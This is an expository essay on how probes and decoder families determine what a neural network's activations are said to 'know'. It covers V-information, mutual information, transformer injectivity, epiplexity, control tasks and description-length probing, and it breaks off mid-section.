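# Which decoder should define what a neural network knows

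## Probes, decoder families and usable information

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous stage, using weights set during training, and passes on a new list of numbers. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, also called its representation of the input, and they aren't labeled with what they represent. To learn what a layer's activations reveal about a photograph or a sentence, a researcher needs a decoder, a function that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Many decoders are possible, and their predictions can differ.

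In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2-Large, an image network that divides a picture into small patches and computes activations for each one. They tested whether the activations of two patches reveal that both belong to the same object, such as one deer in a photograph of overlapping deer. One of their decoders gave each patch a score and added the two scores. Another multiplied the two patches' activations together and then weighted the products. The multiplying decoder was right for 90.2% of pairs at its best layer, where always answering "different objects" would be right for 72.6%. The adding decoder did significantly worse on the same activations. How well the network appears to know which patches belong together therefore depends on the decoder.

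### Probes and families of decoders

Most decoders in this field are probes, which researchers train while keeping the network's weights fixed. A researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the property of interest is known, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the property from them. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether activations reveal properties such as a word's syntactic category or a sentence's length.

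The simplest common probe is linear. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights for each possible answer, $b$ is a constant offset for each answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With two possible answers this is logistic regression. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network in its own right: it passes the activations through one or more layers of its own, so it can respond to combinations of activations that a weighted sum misses.

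The decoders given by all settings of $W$ and $b$ form a decoder family, the set of decoders a researcher is willing to use. The researcher chooses the family, and training then selects one decoder from it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

A probe's score also needs a baseline, which is the score from decoding another source, such as the raw input or an untrained network, in the same way. If a probe can identify a word's part of speech from the word alone, doing it equally well from a deep layer is little evidence that the layers in between helped. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt uses this comparison to define knowledge, so that a system "knows exactly what it makes easier to predict".

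### Measuring information, with and without limits on the decoder

Information theory puts the scores of different decoders on one scale. Suppose a decoder gives probability $q$ to the answer that turns out to be true. Its loss is $-\log_2 q$ bits: almost nothing if it was confident and right, 1 bit if it said fifty-fifty, and 6.6 bits if it gave the truth a 1% chance. Write $Y$ for the property and $R$ for the activations. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the lowest average loss that anyone can reach without seeing the activations, and $H(Y|R)$ is the lowest that anyone can reach after seeing them. Mutual information is the improvement:

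$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|R).$$

"Anyone" includes an observer with unlimited computation, and this is what makes the measure awkward for probing. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, though nobody without the key can read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the observer to a family of decoders $\mathcal{V}$. Each decoder $f$ in the family gives a probability distribution $f[r]$ over answers when it receives activations $r$, and a distribution $f[\varnothing]$ when it receives nothing. They define two predictive $\mathcal{V}$-entropies:

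$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](y)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases, and "inf", for infimum, is the lowest average loss that members of the family can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is again the improvement:

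$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|R).$$

The family must meet a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For any distribution that a decoder in the family can output for some input, the family must also contain a decoder that always outputs that distribution, whether or not it receives the activations. A linear probe meets the condition because its weights can all be zero, which leaves only the offsets. The condition ensures that $\mathcal{V}$-information is never negative and is zero when activations and property are independent. If the family contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family the two can differ, and a network's processing can then increase usable information even though it can't increase mutual information.

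$\mathcal{V}$-information measures how well the best decoder in the family can predict the target, but that decoder need not resemble anything the network does with its activations. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) compares two systems whose internal states carry the same 1 bit of $\mathcal{V}$-information about a yes-or-no target, even though one system classifies every case correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

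### A worked example

Let the activations be two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and let the property be $y = a \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. One decoder family is logistic regression on $(a, b)$, which computes a score $c + w_1a + w_2b$. A larger family can also use the product $ab$.

| $a$ | $b$ | $y$ | Score from $a$ and $b$ | Score with $ab$ added |
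|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $c$ | $-k$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $c + w_1$ | $k$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $c + w_2$ | $k$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $c + w_1 + w_2$ | $-k$ |

A high score means "probably 1". Define the margin $m$ as the score when $y$ is 1, and as minus the score when $y$ is 0, so that a large positive margin means confident and right. The loss is then $\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$. For logistic regression the four margins add up to

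$$-c + (c + w_1) + (c + w_2) - (c + w_1 + w_2) = 0,$$

whatever the weights. The loss curve bends upward, so the average loss over the four cases is at least the loss at the average margin, and a margin of zero costs exactly 1 bit. No choice of weights does better than 1 bit. But guessing a fair bit with no input also costs 1 bit, so the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

If the decoder can also use the product $ab$, with the activations unchanged, it can separate the two classes. Since $y = a + b - 2ab$, the score $k(2a + 2b - 4ab - 1)$ equals $k$ when $y$ is 1 and $-k$ when $y$ is 0. At $k = 5$ the loss is about 0.01 bits. It approaches zero as $k$ grows but never reaches it, which is why the definition needs an infimum. The usable information is therefore $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. Mutual information is also 1 bit, because $a$ and $b$ together determine $y$.

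*Logical Activation Functions* (2021) traces this obstacle to Minsky and Papert's 1969 criticism of single-layer networks and notes that one hidden layer removes it, so an MLP probe would find the bit too. The figure of zero depends on measuring in bits, though. The rule "answer 1 unless both bits are 0" is linear and gets three of the four cases right, so a researcher who scored probes by accuracy could report 75% against a chance level of 50%, even though the activations contain no linearly usable information.

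The deer photograph has much the same structure. Let $a$ and $b$ say which of two deer each patch belongs to, and "different deer" is $a$ XOR $b$. A decoder that adds a score for each patch is stuck where logistic regression is stuck, and the multiplying decoder has the missing product. (Real activations are less tidy than two fair bits, so nobody should expect exactly 0 and 1.)

### What a larger family does to the score

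Enlarging a decoder family can't raise the lowest reachable loss, because all the old decoders remain available. Xu and colleagues prove this for both entropies: if $\mathcal{V} \subseteq \mathcal{U}$, then $H_{\mathcal{U}}(Y) \le H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ and $H_{\mathcal{U}}(Y|R) \le H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|R)$. But $\mathcal{V}$-information is the entropy without input minus the entropy with input, so a larger family lowers it if the first entropy falls further than the second.

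Suppose, for example, that the activations are one fair bit $r$, and that $y = r$. The family has three decoders. One gives 90% probability to $y = r$, one always gives 90% to 1, and one always gives 90% to 0. Optional ignorance holds. With the activations, the best loss is 0.15 bits. Without them, no decoder in the family can give 50% to each value, so the best average loss is 1.74 bits. The usable information is therefore about 1.6 bits, which is absurd because $y$ has only 1 bit of entropy. Adding a fourth decoder that always gives 50% to each value leaves the loss with activations at 0.15 bits but lowers the loss without them to 1 bit, so the usable information falls to 0.85 bits.

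This problem does not arise for ordinary classifiers. Their offsets can match the overall frequency of each label, so linear and MLP probes have the same entropy without input, $H(Y)$. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) states that if both families can model the label distribution, the task is at least as easy for the larger one. Probes that predict a quantity need more care. Xu and colleagues consider linear decoders that predict a number with a fixed spread around it, for which usable information equals the share of variance explained times the variance. Allowing each decoder its own spread enlarges the family and can lower the score.

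All of this concerns the best decoder in a family, but a researcher has only the one that training found. In practice, larger probes sometimes score lower. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how well the language model GPT-OSS-20B would do on mathematics problems, before it began its answer. With the model at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe's predicted success rates had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true rates, compared with 0.11 for an MLP's. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the MLP did better, scoring 0.76 against the linear probe's 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested probes for detecting false answers by the model Mistral to questions in mixed Hindi and English, and reports 0.893 for a linear probe and 0.699 for an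 MLP on the same scale.

An MLP can imitate a linear probe, so shortfalls of that size most likely come from training on limited data. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' error bound, which widens as the decoder family becomes more complex and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times the data. A poor score from a powerful probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

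### Too generous and too strict

Some of the disagreement between decoders is about what "know" means. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but in a format that needs a lot of further processing before it is explicit. A representation can therefore contain information that a decoder can't easily extract. Whether the rest of the network could use that information is a separate question, which depends on what the later layers can compute. The network may also not use information that it could use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize what they see.

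A test is too generous if it credits the network with knowledge it lacks, and too strict if it misses knowledge the network has. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports that MLP probes on forecasting networks predicted properties such as volatility about as well from the first layer as from any later one, although the first layer does little more than re-express the raw data. The paper attributes this to the MLP's ability to recover the raw data and calculate the volatility itself. The probe is therefore an accurate test of what the first layer contains but far too generous as a test of what the network has computed by then. The adding decoder in the deer example is too strict, at least if the standard is what the network could use, because the attention layers of DINOv2 also compare patches by multiplying their activations.

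Researchers have proposed or assumed quite different answers to the question of which decoder should count:

- Any decoder counts, so a network knows whatever its activations contain.
- The easiest decoder counts, so what matters is how little work is left to do, measured for instance by the length of the shortest description of the decoder and its errors.
- Only linear decoders count, since they have little power to solve the task themselves.
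- A limited nonlinear family counts, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) takes the real problem to be which nonlinear families have a principled justification.
- The network's own later layers count, or a probe built like them, an idea known as the architectural bottleneck principle.
- Human-readable readouts count, including those from a verbalizer, a language model that takes activations and produces a description or an answer in ordinary language.

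## Allowing any decoder, and what processing adds

The most permissive of these answers counts every decoder, however large. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the strongest case for it. If the question is how much a representation contains, then the quantity to measure is mutual information, and a probe can only estimate that from below. Write $p$ for the true probabilities of each answer given the activations, and $q$ for the probabilities that a trained probe gives. Then

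$$I(R;Y) = \big[H(Y) - H_q(Y|R)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big].$$

Here $H_q(Y|R)$ is the probe's average loss, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using $q$ in place of $p$. A researcher measures the part in square brackets. The last term is never negative, so the measured score falls short of the mutual information by exactly this extra loss. If a linear probe and an MLP disagree on new data, the higher score is the better estimate.

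Pimentel and colleagues argue that, for mutual information, learning the task and finding the structure are the same thing. They are answering a common worry that a powerful probe learns the task by itself, so its success is weak evidence about the network. Their argument has merit, because if two inputs with different labels produced identical activations, no probe could tell them apart, however much it learned. A probe's success on new data therefore shows that the activations distinguish the cases.

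### Why every layer contains what the input contains

The trouble comes from following the argument through. Let $X$ be the input and let $R = f(X)$ be the activations at some layer.

1. Anyone who can decode $R$ can also decode $X$, by running the network on $X$ first. An observer with unlimited computation therefore does at least as well with the input as with the activations, so $H(Y|X) \le H(Y|R)$ and $I(R;Y) \le I(X;Y)$. This is the data processing inequality. The same reasoning from one layer to the next shows that no layer contains more than the layer before it.
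2. Suppose that the map from inputs to activations is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations. Then some function $g$ recovers the input, $X = g(R)$. It may be hideously complicated, but an unlimited observer can use it.
3. Now run the first step backwards. Anyone who can decode $X$ can decode $R$, by applying $g$ first, so $I(X;Y) \le I(R;Y)$. The two quantities are equal.

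This result holds for any property, any layer and any amount of training. An injective network with random weights contains exactly as much information about grammar as a trained one, and so does the sentence itself. The same applies to facts that a network has learned, such as whether a sentence about geography is true. The sentence's text determines whether it is true, so an unrestricted decoder could contain a complete atlas and use it to work out the answer. A network that has learned geography and one that has learned nothing therefore both get the maximum score.

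Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. They recommend that researchers work out what makes information easy to extract.

Their own measurements also show that real probes fall short of a perfect one. They studied BERT, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the whole sentence, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers. For every estimate they trained 50 MLP probes of varying size and kept the best. BERT's activations should identify the word, and the word determines its fastText numbers, so BERT's activations can't contain less information about parts of speech. Yet the best probe on BERT did worse than the best probe on fastText in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the fastText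 probe left 0.23, so at least 0.13 bits must be the BERT probe's error, which the paper attributes to limited training data. A researcher who adopts the unrestricted standard therefore can't apply it in practice, and can only report how well the best available probe did.

### How far injectivity holds in real transformers

Pimentel and colleagues assumed injectivity, meaning that a network never gives two different sentences the same vector. They argued that such a match would be vanishingly unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. This shows that a network could keep all sentences apart, but the same argument applies to a network that ignores its input and gives every sentence the same vector.

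*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers almost surely map different prompts to different activations at the last token. Most current language models use this design, in which the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which has a different design. For any two different prompts, the distance between their last-token activations is a function of the network's weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first possibility by giving one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. Random initialization therefore avoids a collision with probability one. Gradient descent can't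 squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none, so the guarantee still holds after any fixed number of training steps.

The result concerns prompts, which are finite in number. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the parts of a transformer, such as its normalization layers, aren't invertible on arbitrary vectors. The proof also doesn't cover some activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so can map many inputs to zero over a whole range of weights. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers such as DINOv2 as an open problem. Within the result's scope, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends it to the model's output, the probabilities it gives for the next token.

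The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions directly. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions. A distance below one millionth would have counted as a collision; in Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

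Exact injectivity must fail somewhere, because there are more possible prompts than possible activations. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B at one position are 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying an arbitrary token takes about 17 bits, and specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000. Some prompts of that length must therefore share their last-token activations. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so this matters little for ordinary text.

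Coarser rounding can give different prompts the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that a disturbance can't do this if it moves each vector by less than half the smallest distance between any two. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounding the activations to 8 bits produced no collisions in the sample, while rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

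So the premise is very nearly true of ordinary language models, and recovering the input is sometimes practical too. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the input one token at a time, trying candidates for each token until the network reproduces the recorded activations. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small. This took 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when candidates were tried in random order. SipIt needs the activations at every position. Under the theorem, the activations at the last position alone determine the input, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the general point that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, and the difficulty is in computing it.

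The difficulty of recovering the input varies from model to model. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from the last token's activations alone. With the same decoding model, it recovered different amounts from Gemma, Mistral and two Llama models, even though all four would retain the whole input if they were injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations. The decoding model's family also affected recovery more than its size did.

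A very permissive standard is right for some purposes. Someone deciding whether to store users' activations should consider what the most capable decoder could recover from them, and *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) accordingly treats stored activations as a lossless copy of the user's text. Even for privacy, though, the relevant decoder is one that someone could build and run, because ordinary encryption would offer no protection against an unlimited decoder.

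### How computation makes information usable

Xu and colleagues turn the earlier example of an encrypted message into a formula. Let $X$ be a message encrypted with RSA, a system whose secret key an unlimited observer could compute from its published key. Let $Y$ be the message's topic, $t$ the decryption function and $\mathcal{V}$ a family of ordinary text classifiers. Decryption leaves the mutual information unchanged, but for the classifiers it changes everything:

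$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) \approx 0.$$

If an untrained transformer is injective and receives the encrypted message as a prompt, every layer contains the topic. On the unrestricted view, every layer therefore knows the topic, which seems far too generous for any ordinary purpose.

Xu and colleagues say that decryption creates usable information and so violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) says the inequality still holds, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and doesn't cover usable information.

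The reason lies in the first step of the derivation above, which turned a decoder of $R$ into a decoder of $X$ by running the network first. An unlimited observer can always do this, but a restricted family may not contain the combination of network and decoder. If it contains that combination for each of its decoders, the derivation still holds and processing can't raise the score. Usable information therefore rises only when the network computes something that the decoder family can't.

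### The XOR bits after one layer

The two bits from the earlier example show both sides of this. A linear decoder got nothing about $y = a \text{ XOR } b$ from the bits themselves. Pass them through a layer with two units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
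| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, a linear decoder can now read $y$ perfectly, and the information it can use rises from 0 to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer. An MLP probe could already have computed the XOR from $a$ and $b$, so the layer adds no usable information when measured with that probe.

The same layer also destroys information about $a$. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce the activations (1, 0), which occur half the time and leave $a$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss there is 1 bit. In the other half of cases the activations determine $a$, and the linear score $k(h_1 - 1)$ predicts it correctly with a loss that approaches 0 as $k$ grows. The average loss therefore approaches 0.5 bits, and linear usable information about $a$ falls from 1 bit to 0.5. This time mutual information falls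 too, because the layer isn't injective and no decoder can tell the two merged inputs apart.

An injective layer can also take usable information away. Suppose a network passes on $a$ and $y$. This pair determines both original bits, since $b = a \text{ XOR } y$, so no mutual information is lost. But recovering $b$ now requires computing an XOR, which a linear decoder cannot do. Each cell below gives mutual information first and linear usable information second, in bits.

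| Property | From $(a, b)$ | From $(h_1, h_2)$ | From $(a, y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| $a$ | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 |
| $b$ | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 |

A layer therefore has no single level of knowledge that processing raises or lowers. If a linear probe's score falls from one layer to the next, the network might have discarded the property, as with $a$ in the middle column, or kept it in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read, as with $b$ in the last column.

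### Mutual information as a definition of knowledge

The unrestricted view has a similar problem outside neural networks. Imagine a computer with a camera that searches a shipping container for an object and records where it is. Over many trials with the object in different places, the mutual information between the computer's memory and the object's position increases, as a definition of knowledge should require. But light from the object also strikes the computer's metal case and disturbs its surface microscopically. If those disturbances depend on where the object is, the case also has mutual information with the object's position, yet it seems odd to say that the case knows where the object is.

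A second example shows the opposite error. Suppose the computer examines its own processor with an electron microscope and builds up a circuit diagram. It is surely learning about itself, but by the definition it learns nothing, because the mutual information between any system and itself is its entropy, which was there from the start. This case is easier to repair than the first. The part of memory that holds the diagram does gain information about the processor, so the definition works if one measures the mutual information between that part and the rest of the computer.

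One can also defend the definition of knowledge as mutual information by accepting the odd result that the case knows about the object. On this reply, it does so only when described in microscopic detail, because a description of it as an ordinary lump of metal leaves out the traces. How much information the traces carry depends on what else has disturbed the surface and whether the observer can allow for it. The defender keeps this basic definition and builds richer kinds of knowledge on it by adding the notion of accessibility. Information is accessible to a system, relative to a goal, if having it makes the system better at reaching that goal.

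This is consistent, and it usefully separates containing information from using it, but it moves the difficulty to the added notion. Someone who asks whether a robot vacuum cleaner has learned about human psychology wants to know whether the robot could act on what it learned, not whether an unlimited observer could work out the psychology from its stored video. Mutual information may well be necessary for the robot to do that, but it is far from sufficient.

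### What epiplexity adds

V-information measures how much loss a decoder can remove. It doesn't measure how much the decoder had to learn in order to remove it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that separates the two. Let $D$ be some data, and consider all programs $P$ that can assign probabilities to it within a time limit $T$. The best program minimizes its own length plus its average loss:

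$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(D)]\,\big\}.$$

The length $|P^*|$ is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure worth learning for an observer with that much time. The remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

On these measures, a deterministic computation can add information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. The seed determines the string, so its ordinary entropy is at most $k$. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the entropy is close to $n$ while the epiplexity stays close to a constant, so the generator adds plenty of apparent randomness but almost no structure.

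Other computations add structure. The same paper trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change step by step according to a rule about their neighbors. The models saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under every rule the start determines the result, so the start contains complete information about it. What the models could learn differed greatly:

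- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The models learned it quickly, and both measures were low.
- Rule 30 produces apparent chaos. The models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity was low.
- Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in partly predictable ways. The models kept improving as they received more computation, and epiplexity was high.

More computation doesn't always mean more epiplexity. In a further experiment with rule 54, a model that worked through the intermediate rows one by one did worse than a direct predictor at small budgets. Past a certain budget it did much better, probably because it had found the simple rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. A weaker observer had needed a longer program, full of facts about shapes and collisions, to make up for the simulation that it couldn't afford. (The figures are estimates,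 and one of the paper's two methods typically gives values several times larger than the other.)

Finzi and colleagues also object that V-information limits what a decoder can do but not the effort of finding it. Their own time limit covers both. They note that Xu and colleagues never explicitly proved that usable information can violate the data processing inequality, although the XOR layer above proves it for linear decoders.

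Epiplexity was designed for choosing training data, so applying it to activations is an extension. The natural way to do this is to use its conditional version, finding the best time-limited program for predicting a property from the activations and reporting the program's length and remaining loss separately. If both are low, the decoder has little processing to do. A long program with a low loss means that the property is present in the activations but the decoder has to do much of the processing. A short program with a high loss is ambiguous, because an observer with limited time can't distinguish a missing property from a securely encrypted one.

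## Separating the network's work from the decoder's work

If computation can make information usable without adding any, a network's knowledge might be the information that its computation makes usable. Hewitt therefore defines what a system knows as what it makes easier to predict. To apply this definition, a researcher has to work out how much of a successful prediction is due to the network and how much to the decoder.

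### Two primes, three boxes and a waterfall

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks what people mean by the largest known prime number, which at the time was $p = 2^{43112609} - 1$. Hardly anyone would say that they know $p'$, the first prime larger than $p$, even though this description picks out exactly one number and a computer could eventually print its digits. Aaronson's explanation is that too much work remains to get from the description to the digits. A known algorithm produces the digits of $p$ in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are, but nobody has a comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime. Hewitt adds that the phrase "the next one" isn't the problem, because people would happily say that they know the next even number after $p$.

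Hewitt then imagines three boxes that receive hard satisfiability problems. Each problem is a logical formula with many true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that make the formula true. No known method does this quickly for every formula.

- The gold box prints a solution in zeros and ones.
- The "unk" box prints a solution in the words "blep" and "fren". Its builder tossed a coin to decide which word means true.
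- The "id" box prints a different serial number for each formula.

Hewitt credits the gold and unk boxes with knowledge of satisfiability, but not the id box. Someone with the unk box lacks only one fact, which word means true, and can usually find it by trying both readings on a formula. The id box gives only a serial number that identifies the formula. An unlimited decoder could recover the formula from that number and solve it, but it would have to solve the whole problem itself. Hewitt thinks neural networks are often like the unk box, in that they have done much of the computation but stored the results in an unfamiliar code that the probe has to learn.

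An argument from the philosophy of mind shows that if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, even a waterfall can be described as running a chess program. Suppose $n$ possible starting states of the waterfall turn into $n$ different states. For any rule $\sigma$ that rearranges the numbers from 1 to $n$, we can label the $i$-th starting state $i$ and the state it turns into $\sigma(i)$. Under these labels the waterfall computes $\sigma$, which could be a chess program. Philosophers such as John Searle have concluded that a computation has meaning only relative to an observer.

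Aaronson replies by asking how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. They would need an efficient procedure for turning a position into a starting state of the water, and another for turning the final state into a move. Aaronson expects that, under any reasonable description of the water, those procedures would solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use one and needs similar time and memory.

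This suggests removing the network and checking whether the decoder does just as well without it. Aaronson also draws a stricter lesson from complexity theory, where showing that one problem translates into another means little unless the translator is too weak to solve the problem alone. The XOR example meets this standard because a linear decoder can't compute XOR from the two bits, so if it can read the XOR from a layer, the layer did the computing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the same motive behind a well-known linear probe for sentence structure, whose designers wanted to stop the probe from learning to parse. Few real properties are as clear-cut as XOR, though. A probe for grammar can usually do some of the work itself, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much.

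### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well a probe does on labels that the network can't have learned. They used ELMo, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the rest of the sentence. In the real task, a probe assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "record" might count as a preposition throughout. No rule of grammar predicts such labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. They then calculated

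$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging, but it can memorize most of the random labels. Its lead is therefore poor evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a nonlinear form. Dropout, a popular way to limit a probe's capacity by randomly switching off parts of it during training, didn't help, and selectivity fell slightly to 4.1.

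The same measure gave less clear results on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP was still the most accurate probe after Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity. They conclude that a simpler probe, which multiplies pairs of activations, misses some of the information about sentence structure. A researcher who always chose the most selective probe would also miss that information.

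Ranking the layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe guess the part of speech without any representation of grammar.

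High accuracy on random labels shows only that a probe could have memorized the real ones. The control task also partly tests the network, because the random labels depend on the word, and the network represents which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

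The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's reasoning would recover a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The probes still outscored this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

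Control tasks, which give each word a random label, make little sense if the test words are all new to the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, leaves them out for this reason. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used them in such a setting, for properties of short word sequences. The control probes had negative scores, meaning they did worse than always guessing the average, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

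### Description length

A rule and a memorized table can be equally accurate, but the table takes longer to write down. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) turns this difference in length into a measure. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a type of probe and a way to train it.

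1. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any help from a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same probe on those labels.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gave probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Bob has everything.

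If $r$ stands for the activations and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \,\big|\, r_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

The total is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

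$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\big[\ell(w)\big].$$

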